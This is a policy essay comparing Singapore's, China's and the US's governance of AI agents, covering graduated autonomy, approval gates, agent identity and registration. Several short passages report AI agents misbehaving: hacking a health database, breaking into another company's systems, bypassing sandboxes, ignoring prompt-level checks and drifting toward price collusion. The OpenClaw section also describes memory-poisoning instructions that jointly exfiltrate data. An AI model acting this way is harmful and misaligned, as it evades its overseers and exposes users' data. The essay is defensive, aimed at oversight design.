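Unlike the hypothetical household agent, this agent works at several levels of autonomy in a single morning. It resets a password once the employee confirms, diagnoses a broken connection and waits for an engineer, and leaves a software release alone. A certificate that gave it a single autonomy level would be wrong for most of its work. Tier 3 limits the agent's action space, since the agent has no permission to act there at any level of autonomy.

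Out of every 1,000 tickets, engineers approve about 300 fixes and the agent does not handle about 100. For the other 600, the agent saves its reasoning and a confidence score, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly.

Access requests are the weak spot because the employee who wants the access is also the person who confirms the agent's proposal. Other people may never see the ticket unless it falls into the audit sample. Dayos can withdraw access that the agent should not have granted, but by then the employee may have read information they should not have seen. Permission changes belong to Tier 3, but the agent classifies tickets itself. If it mistakes a permission change for an access request, it could have more freedom than Dayos intended.

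Dayos reports that the change took 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gives no error rate for any tier, and the agent runs on a platform that Dayos sells.

The drug company MSD grades whole agents on five levels of agency, which determine how much scrutiny an agent gets before MSD's 75,000 employees can use it. Agents at low levels go through a light process, those in the middle through an impact assessment, and those higher up through an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. MSD is also building software that enforces its policies while agents run, and it will not enable the higher levels until this is in place. A company could use both methods, grading an agent to decide how closely to examine it and grading its actions to decide what it may do alone.

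### Checkpoints, reviewers and gradual release

IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions. Its examples of irreversible actions include making payments and sending communications, and an unusual action might be choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. A company that applied this literally to a customer service agent would have to approve every reply, but IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow is impractical at scale.

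The framework therefore advises that requests to the reviewer be short and state the risk. For high-risk actions, the reviewer might have to write a justification before answering. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complicated commands. For a database backup, it tells the developer that the command will copy the data and leave the original unchanged. This addresses a fault that researchers found in other agents, whose prompts showed a command but not its effect.

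IMDA also wants companies to check their reviewers. Reviewers who almost never override the agent, or who respond very quickly, may be approving actions without reading them. Response times are the better evidence, because a reviewer can't read a long plan in one second. If no reviewer is available, the system should refuse the action.

IMDA suggests starting a roll-out with experienced users, trusted tools and low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital public services, did this in October 2025, when it gave its own staff two coding agents for use on less critical systems, without connections to outside tool servers. It is now extending them to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later, with a list of approved servers. GovTech also found that constant approval requests wore users out, so it let them run agents inside a sandbox, which limits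 what the agents can do but lets them execute some commands without asking.

IMDA suggests reviewing changes to a released agent in proportion to their risk, with a light review for refinements to a prompt and a full one for a new model or a change in autonomy. This is more specific than the proposal for autonomy certificates, which left "minor" changes undefined. But if an agent asks before paying only because its prompt tells it to, deleting one sentence from the prompt removes that check. This is one reason IMDA prefers limits that the surrounding software enforces.

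Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, places strict limits of this kind on its payroll agent. Before each monthly payroll run, its human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that lists the records it may use, the expense limits and a ceiling on the total transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The agent never receives salary figures or bank details, so a fraudster can't trick it into revealing them.

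### Identifying agents and informing users

Each agent should have its own cryptographically verifiable identity, issued by a central system in the organisation that also tracks the agent's permissions. The organisation should also record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. The agent's authority should be narrow, time-limited and non-transferable. IMDA admits that current identity systems are poorly suited to this. Most are designed for one person with a fixed set of permissions, while an agent may serve several people with different rights or start other agents.

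IMDA would allow a company to tie an agent's identity to a supervising agent, a person or a department. Responsibility could then pass through several agents before reaching anyone who could answer for a mistake, so each supervising agent also needs a named person responsible for it.

Organisations should tell users when they are interacting with an agent. They should also explain what it is authorised to do and decide, how it collects and uses data, what the user is responsible for (such as double-checking its answers) and which person to contact if it goes wrong. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they can still do the job when the agent fails. Workday, which sells personnel software, gives users of its recruiting agent factsheets that list its functions and limits. The agent may compare candidates with a job's requirements and remind interviewers of appointments,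 but may not decide whom to hire or change an employee's records.

A public disclosure duty would go further by requiring every company to answer the same questions. Under the framework, one company can write a factsheet like Workday's and another a single line in a chat window, which makes the two hard to compare. The disclosures that IMDA tells buyers to seek from vendors stay between buyer and vendor. The register of agent identities is internal, so an airline can't use it to find out whose agent has placed an order. The framework also doesn't require companies to publish test results, the largest gap that the AI Agent Index found.

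In May 2026, Sylvia Lim, a member of parliament, asked how the government would ensure accountability without explicit disclosure requirements, and what would turn the "voluntary code" into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors. In its written answer, MDDI (2026) repeated the advice on human review and openness towards users and said that it would keep monitoring how sectors use agents, but it did not say what would lead to enforceable standards.

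### Version 1.5 and the OpenClaw case

Version 1.5 appeared less than four months after the first version and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA added two risk factors: a system's overall complexity and its reliance on agents that third parties supply or run. It also added risks that arise when agents interact, such as pricing agents that drift towards higher prices without being told to collude. The version also introduced company case studies and advice on override rates, response times and reviewing changes. The June update added a case study from MSD to the May text. Most of the cases are companies' accounts of their own systems, and many of the companies sell AI products or services, so the cases are better evidence of what is feasible than of what goes wrong.

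Six days before version 1.5, IMDA applied the framework to OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant with few safeguards of its own. People instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Slack. By default it can open any file that its owner can, and in a shared channel it may obey anyone who posts. IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026) cites more than 400 known vulnerabilities by late April, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. Attackers can also plant instructions in its long-term memory that look harmless separately, such as one to gather all the data for a financial report in one place and another to copy any such collection to an outside backup.

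For OpenClaw, IMDA recommends graduated autonomy by name. The approval gate should be built into the surrounding system, because an agent can bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt. The off switch, network limits and logs should also be beyond the agent's control. IMDA suggests testing the gate, for example by asking OpenClaw to clean up a folder and checking that it shows what it plans to delete and waits for approval. IMDA also advises splitting the work among several agents with narrow roles, so that an attacker who takes over the calendar agent doesn't also get access to the code.

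Guidance written for organisations does not fully suit people who use OpenClaw at home. A parent who installs it is in effect both deployer and user, and has no IT department to build an approval gate. The *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA), partly fills this gap with separate advice for individuals, such as keeping passwords and financial records out of the agent's reach. In effect, this advises families not to use OpenClaw to pay their bills.

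### Whether voluntary guidance changes conduct

There appear to be no public figures on how many organisations follow the framework, and no authority appears to audit them against it. In February a member of parliament, Cai Yinzhou, asked how the ministry would audit AI models for compliance with the Model AI Governance Framework. MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing.

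The case studies can't establish whether the guidance works, because they don't show what the companies would have done without it. GovTech's staged release began three months before the framework existed. IMDA set out to collect current good practice, so some of its examples were bound to come from organisations that already had good practices. Deloitte's figures, in The Business Times' *The most AI-confident organisations are often the most exposed*, suggest that such organisations are a minority. About 72% of businesses in Singapore plan to deploy agents within two years, but only 14% of leaders say they have mature governance. These figures are self-reported and come from the framework's first year, so they are at best a baseline for later comparison.

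The government argues that it can revise guidance quickly and learn from it before legislating. In a July answer, MDDI (2026) wrote that sector guidelines "may not be for compliance at the outset" but give regulators useful feedback for later policy. It added that existing laws already cover many risks, and that employers who use AI will still have to comply with the coming Workplace Fairness Act. In August, Cai asked what standard of care applied to companies whose agents act without human review, and whether high-consequence uses would face mandatory rules. MDDI (2026) pointed him to the framework and to the July answer, which leaves open whether a company that ignored the guidance would count as careless after an accident.

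Pressure grew in October, after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian health database. The government is now reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems, according to The Business Times' *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*. Teo said that limits should depend on the sensitivity of the data and systems, the agent's autonomy, and how severe and remediable the harm could be. These are close to the factors in the framework. She said riskier uses might require independently verifiable evidence of safeguards, but she opposed forcing developers to give the government access to their models, because companies might then share less. The government still relied on encouragement for most private firms. Her deputy Tan Kiat How urged them to "take appropriate care and responsibility", according to CNA's *Singapore government running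 trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly*.

A week later IMDA released a starter kit for testing agents. It covers which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents* also reports the first five accredited AI testing companies, four of which are listed as contributors to the framework. Accreditation is evidence of a tester's competence, but AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation* states that it does not guarantee that a tested system is completely safe. Companies can now buy outside testing, but it is voluntary and they can keep the results private.

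The Business Times opinion piece *How human should an AI agent seem?* argues that Singapore's guardrails deal with what agents can do and should extend to the personas they present.

The framework probably helps companies that want to be careful, because they don't have to work out the questions on their own. It gives a careless company little reason to change unless a customer, an insurer or a regulator asks about it.

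In finance, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and regulator, issued guidelines on AI risk in October that apply to every financial institution. They take effect in two stages, in October 2027 and October 2028. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, institutions must keep an inventory of their AI uses, including the approved uses and the people accountable, and consider a system's autonomy when they assess its risk. The guidelines combine standardised internal disclosure with graded controls, and MAS supervises the firms they apply to. A bank that offers its customers the household agent would remain accountable for it even though another company built it.

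The guidelines cover AI in general. In July, MAS proposed safeguards specifically for agents, which could mean more checks before an agent carries out a task, according to CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026). The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* reports that MAS plans to consult the industry again in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

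## China: three classes of decision and a tiered regime for agents

China's government, like Singapore's, began with a document that carries no penalties, but one ministry has since turned parts of it into checks that phone makers must pass. On 8 May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents jointly with the National Development and Reform Commission, which handles economic planning, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The Opinions divide an agent's decisions into three classes by the user's part in them, and divide agents into a strict and a light tier by where people use them. They also include plans for a platform for registering agents.

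### A policy document that directs later rules

In Chinese law, the National People's Congress passes statutes, the State Council (the central government) issues administrative regulations, and ministries issue rules. Only these and their local equivalents can establish penalties. Implementation opinions rank lower. Ministries use them to explain how they will carry out a higher policy and which rules and standards they plan to write, so a private company's binding duties come from later measures or existing laws.

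The Implementation Opinions fall under the State Council's "AI+" initiative (2025). The initiative aims for agents, new smart devices and similar products to pass 70% adoption by 2027, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026). The lawyer Wang Xinrui, whose comments appear in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, describes the Opinions as a supporting document. He thinks they mainly give governments, state firms and large platforms rules for pilots, testing and rollout, and that legislation will follow.

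Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes a full translation of the Opinions. They have 38 numbered items, many of which use verbs such as "explore" and "encourage", and none sets a penalty or a start date. Nair (2026), in *China activates world's first national AI agent governance framework*, wrongly calls the Opinions one of two binding regulations that took effect on 15 July. The timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued implementation opinions on standardised application and innovative development* (2026) records only their adoption on 8 May. The other measure Nair names is a regulation on human-like AI services, and the July date may apply only to that one.

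### Three classes of decision

Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between three classes of decision. Only the user may make reserved decisions. The agent may make authorised decisions once the user has given permission. It may make autonomous decisions by itself, though the user keeps the right to know about them and the final say over them. The agent must also stay within what its user has authorised.

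The three agencies didn't define the boundaries between the classes. Item 6 gives no examples and doesn't specify who should classify each decision. A Chinese developer has only a general condition that the boundaries respect the law, social morality and ethical norms, with no test like the one Dayos applied to its helpdesk tickets in Singapore. The family's household agent shows how much this leaves undecided.

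| Action | Likely class | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Taking out a loan in a parent's name | Reserved | Whether the loan belongs here at all |
| Making a first payment to a new payee | Authorised | Whether a parent must approve each payment |
| Booking non-refundable flights to Lisbon | Authorised | Whether the original request, with its €1,500 limit, already counts as permission |
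| Paying the monthly electricity bill | Authorised or autonomous | Whether one standing permission is enough, and up to what amount |
| Reading bank statements to plan the trip | Unclear | Whether using data counts as a decision |
| Comparing fares, setting reminders | Autonomous | When the family must hear about it, and in how much detail |

Most of these questions depend on what counts as authorisation. If one tap during set-up is enough, almost everything the agent does is authorised and the rule forbids very little. If every action needs its own approval, the family gets a stream of requests like those that coding-agent users learn to accept without reading. Item 22 promotes using agents for online shopping, navigation, bill payment and office work, so the agencies probably didn't mean to reserve payments for users.

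Reserved decisions are the most important class because users could not delegate them to an agent even if they wanted to. A parent, for example, could not have the agent handle a loan application from start to finish. There is no agreement yet on which decisions belong in this class.

The user's final say over autonomous decisions also has little effect when an action can't be undone. A parent can delete a reminder that the agent set for the wrong day, but can't recover the money if the agent has already bought a non-refundable ticket. A later rule could solve this by limiting autonomous decisions to actions that the user can reverse. It would still do little for outsiders, such as a landlord whose rent went to somebody else, because item 6 gives rights only to users.

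### A strict tier and a light tier

Item 11 sorts agents by where they are used and how much impact they could have. In sensitive sectors and key industries, the cyberspace authorities and the sector's regulator decide which uses to permit. They can also require companies to file their agents with the authorities, submit them for testing and recall faulty ones. In lower-risk fields such as entertainment and office work, companies assess their own compliance and report information, while platforms and industry bodies do most of the oversight.

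Item 11 doesn't mention autonomy, so the tiers and the classes of decision run side by side. Four invented agents show how they combine.

| | Strict tier | Light tier |
|---|---|---|
| A person makes each decision | Suggests diagnoses to a doctor | Drafts emails for a clerk to send |
| The agent decides alone | Balances supply and demand on a power grid | Answers routine office email overnight |

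The diagnosis agent could face filing and testing even though a doctor makes every decision. The overnight email agent would probably face neither, although it ranks at level 5 on the Washington scale and the diagnosis agent ranks near the bottom. Regulating by where an agent is used is practical, because a regulator can establish that a hospital uses a product far more easily than it can measure the product's autonomy. But an unattended email agent can send a thousand customers the wrong price overnight. Regulators could treat autonomy as part of an agent's potential impact, though nothing in the item directs them to.

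The household agent is hard to place in a tier because it does chores that resemble office work but also moves money. Item 11 doesn't list the sensitive sectors, and item 3 supports mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security but leaves out finance. Geopolitechs expects agents close to finance to meet stricter demands, yet item 22 groups bill payment with shopping and navigation. It is also unclear whether a tier covers the whole product or each of its uses. If it covers each use, the agent could book hotels under light rules and pay the rent under strict ones.

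### Registration, identity codes and outside testing

On disclosure, item 4 proposes exploring registration platforms for agents. A platform would manage agents' digital identities, let people and software search for them, and hold declarations of what each can do. Users could look up an agent's developer, how it is deployed, its interface protocols and its compliance certificates. The AI Agent Index researchers had to piece some of this information together from public documents. The list does not include test results or past incidents, where the Index found many gaps.

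Item 12 partly makes up for this by encouraging outside bodies to test agents' functions, performance, quality and compliance, and to recognise each other's results. Buyers could then use these results when choosing a product. Item 14 adds a voluntary credit rating, which could count against companies that hide defects.

The agencies also want companies to adopt the Agent Interconnection Protocol (AIP) and related standards, which let agents from different makers recognise and work with one another. In June China's market regulator published seven national standards for this. Fan Kefeng, of the standards institute that helped explain them to the press, said the parts on identity codes answer "who am I" and the part on description answers "what can I do", according to udn's *大陸發布首套智能體互聯國家標準 擬建立Agent「數位身分證」* (2026). The description part covers much of the same information as an Agent Card.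 The other parts cover the overall design and how agents find each other, interact and call tools.

Organisers of a Beijing meeting on 21 July issued the first 2,000-plus identity codes to agents in key industries. The standards are guidance documents, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準應用推進，首批智能體身份碼完成發放* (2026), so companies can ignore them for now. Etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026) reports that the market regulator intends to make the identity-code standard mandatory eventually and to develop standards for auditing agents and for transactions between them.

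A code would let an airline trace the developer behind a mistaken order, but it would not show that anyone had tested the agent. Han Xia, who helps lead an MIIT advisory committee, said in July that identifiers and protocols were still not unified and that the safety rules needed more work (祝, 2026, *智能体互联网从概念走向落地，首套国家级标准体系出炉*).

### Phones, filings and a mandatory standard

The most concrete measure since May concerns phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. These devices need a licence to connect to China's networks, and on 6 November MIIT added agents to the licence checks. According to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*, makers must show that the agent works properly with the device and must have its fraud risks assessed. Each agent should carry a unique identity code that follows the June standards. App stores may not supply an agent for a device model it doesn't suit,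 and they must either set a deadline for fixing agents that haven't passed the checks or remove them.

MIIT also regulates updates. Before a phone maker upgrades an agent over the air, it must send the ministry a plan that covers timing, scale, intended users, services, data security and protection against fraud. It then submits a report on the upgrade, and may formally offer the new version only after experts have assessed it and the ministry has sought comments. These requirements are stricter than California's for driverless-car software, and could catch an update that quietly removed an approval gate. It is less clear whether they cover changes that a company makes on its own servers, where the agent's model may run.

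Unlike item 6, the notice gives some protection to companies affected by an agent's actions. App stores must get developers to declare, by electronic signature, whether agents may operate their apps. An agent may not access an app without that consent, so the household agent could use an airline's app only if the airline had agreed. The rule would also let the owner of a dominant app shut out rivals' agents.

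The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, will work with testing bodies to build a database of agent versions and device models, according to Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规*. The database is narrower than the planned registration platform, since it covers which agent runs on which device.

Companies already have to file or register many agents under the 2023 rules on generative AI. The rules cover services, including agents, that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. According to Mondaq's legal guide *企业AI备案了吗？*, a company that runs its own model files the service, while one whose product calls a model already on file registers the product with the local cyberspace office. A company that connects the household agent to somebody else's filed model would therefore normally need to register it. An agent that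 only a company's own staff use is generally exempt.

By 30 April 2026 the authorities had 868 services on file and 530 registered applications or features. Companies that ignore these duties risk fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,700) and orders to shut down, according to the law firm Reed Smith. In the first phase of a campaign that began in April, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. That total doesn't show how many were agents, or how many had acted beyond their permissions rather than failed to register or carried banned content.

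In September the CAC announced filings for three AI services that run on phones, including Honor's YOYO Claw and Xiaomi's miclaw. etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026) shows that these filings fall under the generative AI rules, so they are not evidence that the strict tier in item 11 is in operation.

A mandatory standard could fill more of the gap. In July the national standards authority approved a project to write basic safety requirements for agents offered to the public. The CAC oversees the project, and China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, leads the drafting with two technical institutes. 宜 (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, reports that the standard should turn broad safety limits into requirements that testers can check, and give regulators a legal basis for controlling market access. It would apply to public-facing agents in general, so even those in the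 light tier could face compulsory requirements. Standard-setters have also published draft safety requirements for how agents interact with each other and with tools, according to MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026). Neither text was in force at the end of July, and the mandatory standard was still being drafted in September.

On 4 November, 20 organisations, including CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary convention on agents. They promised to assess risks, monitor agents while they run and build in circuit breakers. They also promised users the right to know, the right to choose and final control over important matters, according to Zaobao's *华为腾讯等20机构发布AI代理自律公约 防范越权操作等风险* (2026). Item 6 gives users the final say over all of an agent's autonomous decisions, so the convention's right may be considerably narrower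 because it covers only "important" matters.

Other proposals are still pending. According to Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, two ministries proposed export controls in October that would require licences for frontier agents and ban exports of those used in highly sensitive areas, such as the military. The legislature has put a general AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* it had not published an official draft by August.

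### Early rules and a target for adoption

Supporters can point out that phone makers had specific checks to pass only six months after the Opinions. MIIT already licensed the devices, so it did not have to wait for a new statute. Companies also struggle to build a common identity system alone, since an identity code is of little use to an airline until most agents carry one. Wang argues that central coordination saves firms from duplicating basic work. Classifying each decision separately also suits the household agent better than assigning one level to the whole product would.

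The user's rights are simple enough for a family to understand, and they give later rule-writers a fixed starting point. But until someone specifies which decisions belong in each of the three classes, a company can describe nearly any product as respecting those rights. The mandatory standard is the best chance to do this. If it lists the decisions that no user may hand over, testers can check whether an agent refuses to make them. If it repeats the wording of item 6, each company will decide for itself where the boundaries are, much as in Singapore.

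The second objection concerns state control. Item 5 requires agents' behaviour to conform to "mainstream societal values" as well as the law, and item 28 promotes agents for guiding public opinion. A register that helps investigators trace a payment scam would also help officials find an agent and remove it for what it tells users. The platform as described would hold information about developers and products, not users. But if every order carried an agent's code and the code could be linked to its owner, the owner's purchases would be much easier to track. Any register of agents creates some of this risk, but the risk is greater where the same authority polices both security and speech, as the CAC does.

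The adoption target is also a problem, because the agencies that set limits on agents must also promote their use. Officials can count the people who use agents far more easily than they can count the mistaken payments a rule prevented. As 2027 approaches, they have a reason to put more decisions in the autonomous class and more products in the light tier. The Opinions provide for monitoring and adjustment, but they contain no safety target to match the 70% adoption target.

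Part of the disagreement is about how dangerous agents are. According to Geopolitechs, many Chinese experts think that limits on computing power, credit and access, together with the ability to shut a system down, can contain an agent, and that some American warnings assume unlimited resources and permissions. A €500 ceiling on the household agent's card does cap what the family can lose in one go, but the agent could still pay the wrong landlord €400. Such limits also work only if the agent can't get around them, which not all Chinese officials take for granted. Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, said in September that frontier models bypassing their sandboxes and attacking outside systems called for particular vigilance, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*.

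## The United States: agent identity standards and a bill to register consumer agents

Congress has passed no law written for AI agents, so federal policy on them consists of voluntary standards and a handful of bills. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes technical standards but does not regulate companies, is working on how an agent should prove its identity and its user's permission. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, has proposed that companies offering consumer agents register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Both efforts concern agents already in use, and neither was designed for incidents like the one in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into another company's systems.

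### NIST's tenets for agent identity

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to FDD's *Eyeing China’s Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), a think-tank brief. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) lists three aims: industry-led standards, with American leadership in international standards bodies; open-source protocols for agents; and research on agents' security and identity. The identity work seems to have progressed furthest. A concept paper from the same month, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), asked organisations how they might identify agents on their systems and what information about each agent was essential, and drew more than 600 responses.

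In August NIST's staff described mistakes that organisations currently make, including shared passwords, access keys that last too long, excessive permissions and too many approval requests, according to *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿* in the Japanese trade publication @IT. If the family's agent signs in to the bank with a parent's password, the bank's records show the parent making every payment, and it is hard to tell later whether the parent or the agent made a particular payment. Constant approval requests also blur responsibility, because people who click by reflex put their names to decisions they never really made.

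NIST points to one alternative, a "flight plan" that the user approves in advance, and software stops the agent if it departs from the plan. In Yan's experiment, people who could set rules in advance mostly told the agent to ask them later. But a plan for one trip may be easier to get right than a rule for all spending.

Ten design tenets followed on 27 October, in a NIST blog post by Booth and colleagues (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. (Federal bodies now write "super intelligence" for AI, because of a presidential order described in MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The new term covers the same technologies.)

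Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the tenets. Under them, the family's agent would sign in to the bank as itself, and the bank could trace it to the parent who started it. The agent would get only the access it needs, for a limited time, which for the Lisbon trip might mean spending up to €1,500 before the end of June. A parent could withdraw that access without changing a password. A person would have to step in as the stakes rise, for instance before a first payment to a new landlord. Every action would go into a record that the agent can't alter.

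The tenets also separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it tries to do. If a forged invoice leads the agent to attempt a €5,000 payment that exceeds its permissions, software outside the model still blocks it. This is one of the defences against a "confused deputy" attack, in which an outsider tricks a program into using authority it legitimately holds. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". The separation wouldn't stop the agent from paying a forged €90 electricity bill that falls within its permissions.

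Organisations are supposed to apply the tenets according to the risk of an agent's transactions, the environment it runs in, and the data, tools and skills it can use. This is graduated autonomy based on risk, though the factors do not include a numbered autonomy level.

NIST accepts that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations in business and consumer settings, then a practice guide with working examples. The guide will be voluntary, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects NIST's agent standards to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions. A bank's regulator could then ask it about the standards.

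### What a website can learn about an agent

Software can already disclose some information about an agent automatically, using an Agent Card to describe an agent that other software may want to contact, or a signed web request to identify an agent that is making contact.

Suppose the family's airline runs a customer service agent, and the household agent needs to change a booking.

1. The airline publishes an Agent Card, a small file at a standard address on its website. It gives the agent's name and version, the company behind it, where to send requests, which tasks it accepts and how callers must log in.
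2. The household agent fetches the file and finds that the airline's agent accepts booking changes.
3. If the airline has signed the card, the household agent checks the signature against the airline's public key.

The signature verifies the card's origin but not its claims. If the card lists refunds as a task, the household agent still can't tell whether the airline's agent handles them correctly.

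Now suppose the household agent visits the airline's ordinary website to buy the tickets. This time the airline wants to know who is calling.

1. The household agent's provider creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one private and publishes the other on its own website.
2. When the agent requests a page, the provider's software uses the private key to sign a few facts about the request, such as the airline's web address and a time when the signature expires.
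3. The airline's server reads from the request where to find the public key, fetches it and checks the signature.

OpenAI signs ChatGPT Agent's requests in this way. An impostor without the private key can't produce a valid signature, and a copied signature soon expires and won't work on another company's site.

| What the airline wants to know | What a valid signature tells it |
|---|---|
| Which company runs the agent? | The company that holds the key |
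| Which customer is it acting for? | Nothing, unless the customer also logs in |
| Did the customer allow this purchase at this price? | Nothing |
| Has a hidden instruction misled the agent? | Nothing |
| Has anybody tested it? | Nothing |

A missing signature is even less informative. People's browsers don't normally sign requests, so an airline that refused all unsigned visitors would also turn away its human customers. A fraudster's agent can pass for a person by omitting the signature, and so can a legitimate one, since most products in the AI Agent Index have no documented practice of identifying themselves.

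To prove it has permission, the agent would need a further credential, which the parent issues and the airline can check. The credential might state that the agent can buy four tickets to Lisbon until 30 June. If it also stated the family's budget, the airline would learn how much it could charge. A better design would let the airline confirm that a price is within the limit without seeing the limit. Warner's bill would direct NIST to identify open protocols for such credentials, or to write model standards if none exist.

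### The AI AGENT Act

Warner published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051. Its official title, in the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives its purposes as promoting competition and making it cheaper for consumers to switch between online services. The June draft, the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives more detail. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same main parts in the introduced bill, though particular figures may have changed.

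Under the draft, users of a large online platform could appoint an outside agent to shop, post or change settings for them on the same terms as if they did it themselves. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Large platforms would have to maintain an interface for these agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. An agent could do nothing on the platform that its user could not, which matches IMDA's rule of thumb in Singapore. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) compares the idea to a 1968 ruling that made US telephone monopolies let customers connect their own devices.

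The US bill would require a shopping site as large as Amazon to admit the family's agent, even if the site would prefer customers to use its own agent. China's rules for phones instead require an app's developer to consent before an agent may operate the app.

Under the bill, a provider would have to register with the FTC before any of its agents used a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers register by attesting to their own compliance, and the FTC or a recognised certifier would then evaluate each registration within 180 days. The bill does not specify whether an agent could operate before that evaluation was complete.

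The register would list providers, but the draft does not specify any facts that each must report about its agents, such as test results, a list of tools or the points at which an agent asks for approval. The FTC could ask for these in its rules. Without them, the register would help an airline find out which company to complain to, but would be of little use to a family choosing between two agents.

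The draft also counts anyone who runs an agent purely for their own use as a provider. A parent who installed OpenClaw at home and connected it to a large shopping site would therefore have to register with a federal agency, perhaps by filling in a self-attestation form, and would owe themselves the duties that the bill imposes on providers.

If a provider or one of its agents violated those duties, the FTC could deregister the provider. Large platforms could then refuse all its agents, which for a small company might be worse than a fine. California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was narrower, since it left the company's city service running. The draft comes closest to graduated autonomy in letting the FTC set special terms for particular commercial settings, including how much access an agent may have, in light of the risks to privacy, finances and personal safety. For example, the FTC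 could let agents pay existing payees but not open accounts.

Platforms could refuse an agent whose provider hadn't registered, one that repeatedly facilitated fraud, or one whose user had withdrawn consent. They could also set security standards, which the FTC would publish. A platform that refused an agent for failing those standards would have to give the provider its reasons, allow time to fix the problem (provisionally 14 days) and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider could appeal to the FTC. The platforms' reports would be public, apart from personal and sensitive business information, and could become a useful record of how agents fail.

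### Duties of loyalty and certification

In a one-page summary, the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) promises agents with "a duty of loyalty to their user". Under the draft, an agent may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. It must take the same care as a prudent person. It may use the user's data only as needed for the service, never for advertising or profiling, and must keep real-time records that the user can see on request. Neither a contract nor the user's consent can waive these duties.

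The hotel in Lisbon pays its commission to the household agent's provider, but the draft prohibits conduct that benefits "the custodial user agent", its term for a consumer's agent. A court might well treat the agent and its provider as one. If it didn't, the family could still argue that they reasonably expected the agent to choose on price and quality, and the provider could not defeat that argument with a clause in its terms of service.

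The draft also limits when agents can hand work to other agents. On the Washington scale, the household agent could act as approver for a specialist hotel agent, with no person involved. Under the draft, the household agent could pass on the family's authority to another company's agent only with the user's express and specific permission, and the other agent would owe the same duties.

The FTC could recognise independent certification bodies, which would have to publish standards at least as strict as the bill's duties and assess agents against them periodically. A certificate in good standing would create a rebuttable presumption of compliance. If the FTC pursued a certified provider over the Lisbon hotel, the provider would be presumed to have met its duties unless the FTC produced evidence to the contrary.

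The presumption gives companies a legal reason to seek certification. It also makes a lax certifier more damaging, because an undeserved certificate would make the FTC's case harder. The draft excludes any certifier that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that earns most of its revenue from one. A certifier that earned 30% of its revenue from each of three large providers would still qualify.

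These certificates would attest to an agent's loyalty and care, whereas an autonomy certificate would state how far it acts alone. Loyalty is probably harder to test than autonomy. Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, says that keeping agents faithful and verifying that they haven't strayed is a very hard technical problem, and doubts that even cooperative companies can entirely control what their agents do. An assessor can check fairly easily whether an agent keeps records, but judging whether it picked the best hotel would require knowing about options that nobody recorded.

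### What the bill leaves open

Davis Wright Tremaine's main criticism of the bill concerns agents' mistakes. If someone asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and it books one that costs far more than they expected, the bill doesn't settle whether the booking binds them or how to divide the loss among the customer, the hotel, the platform and the provider. The June draft would postpone part of the problem by having a group of federal agencies develop proposals to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' mistakes, fraud and misuse.

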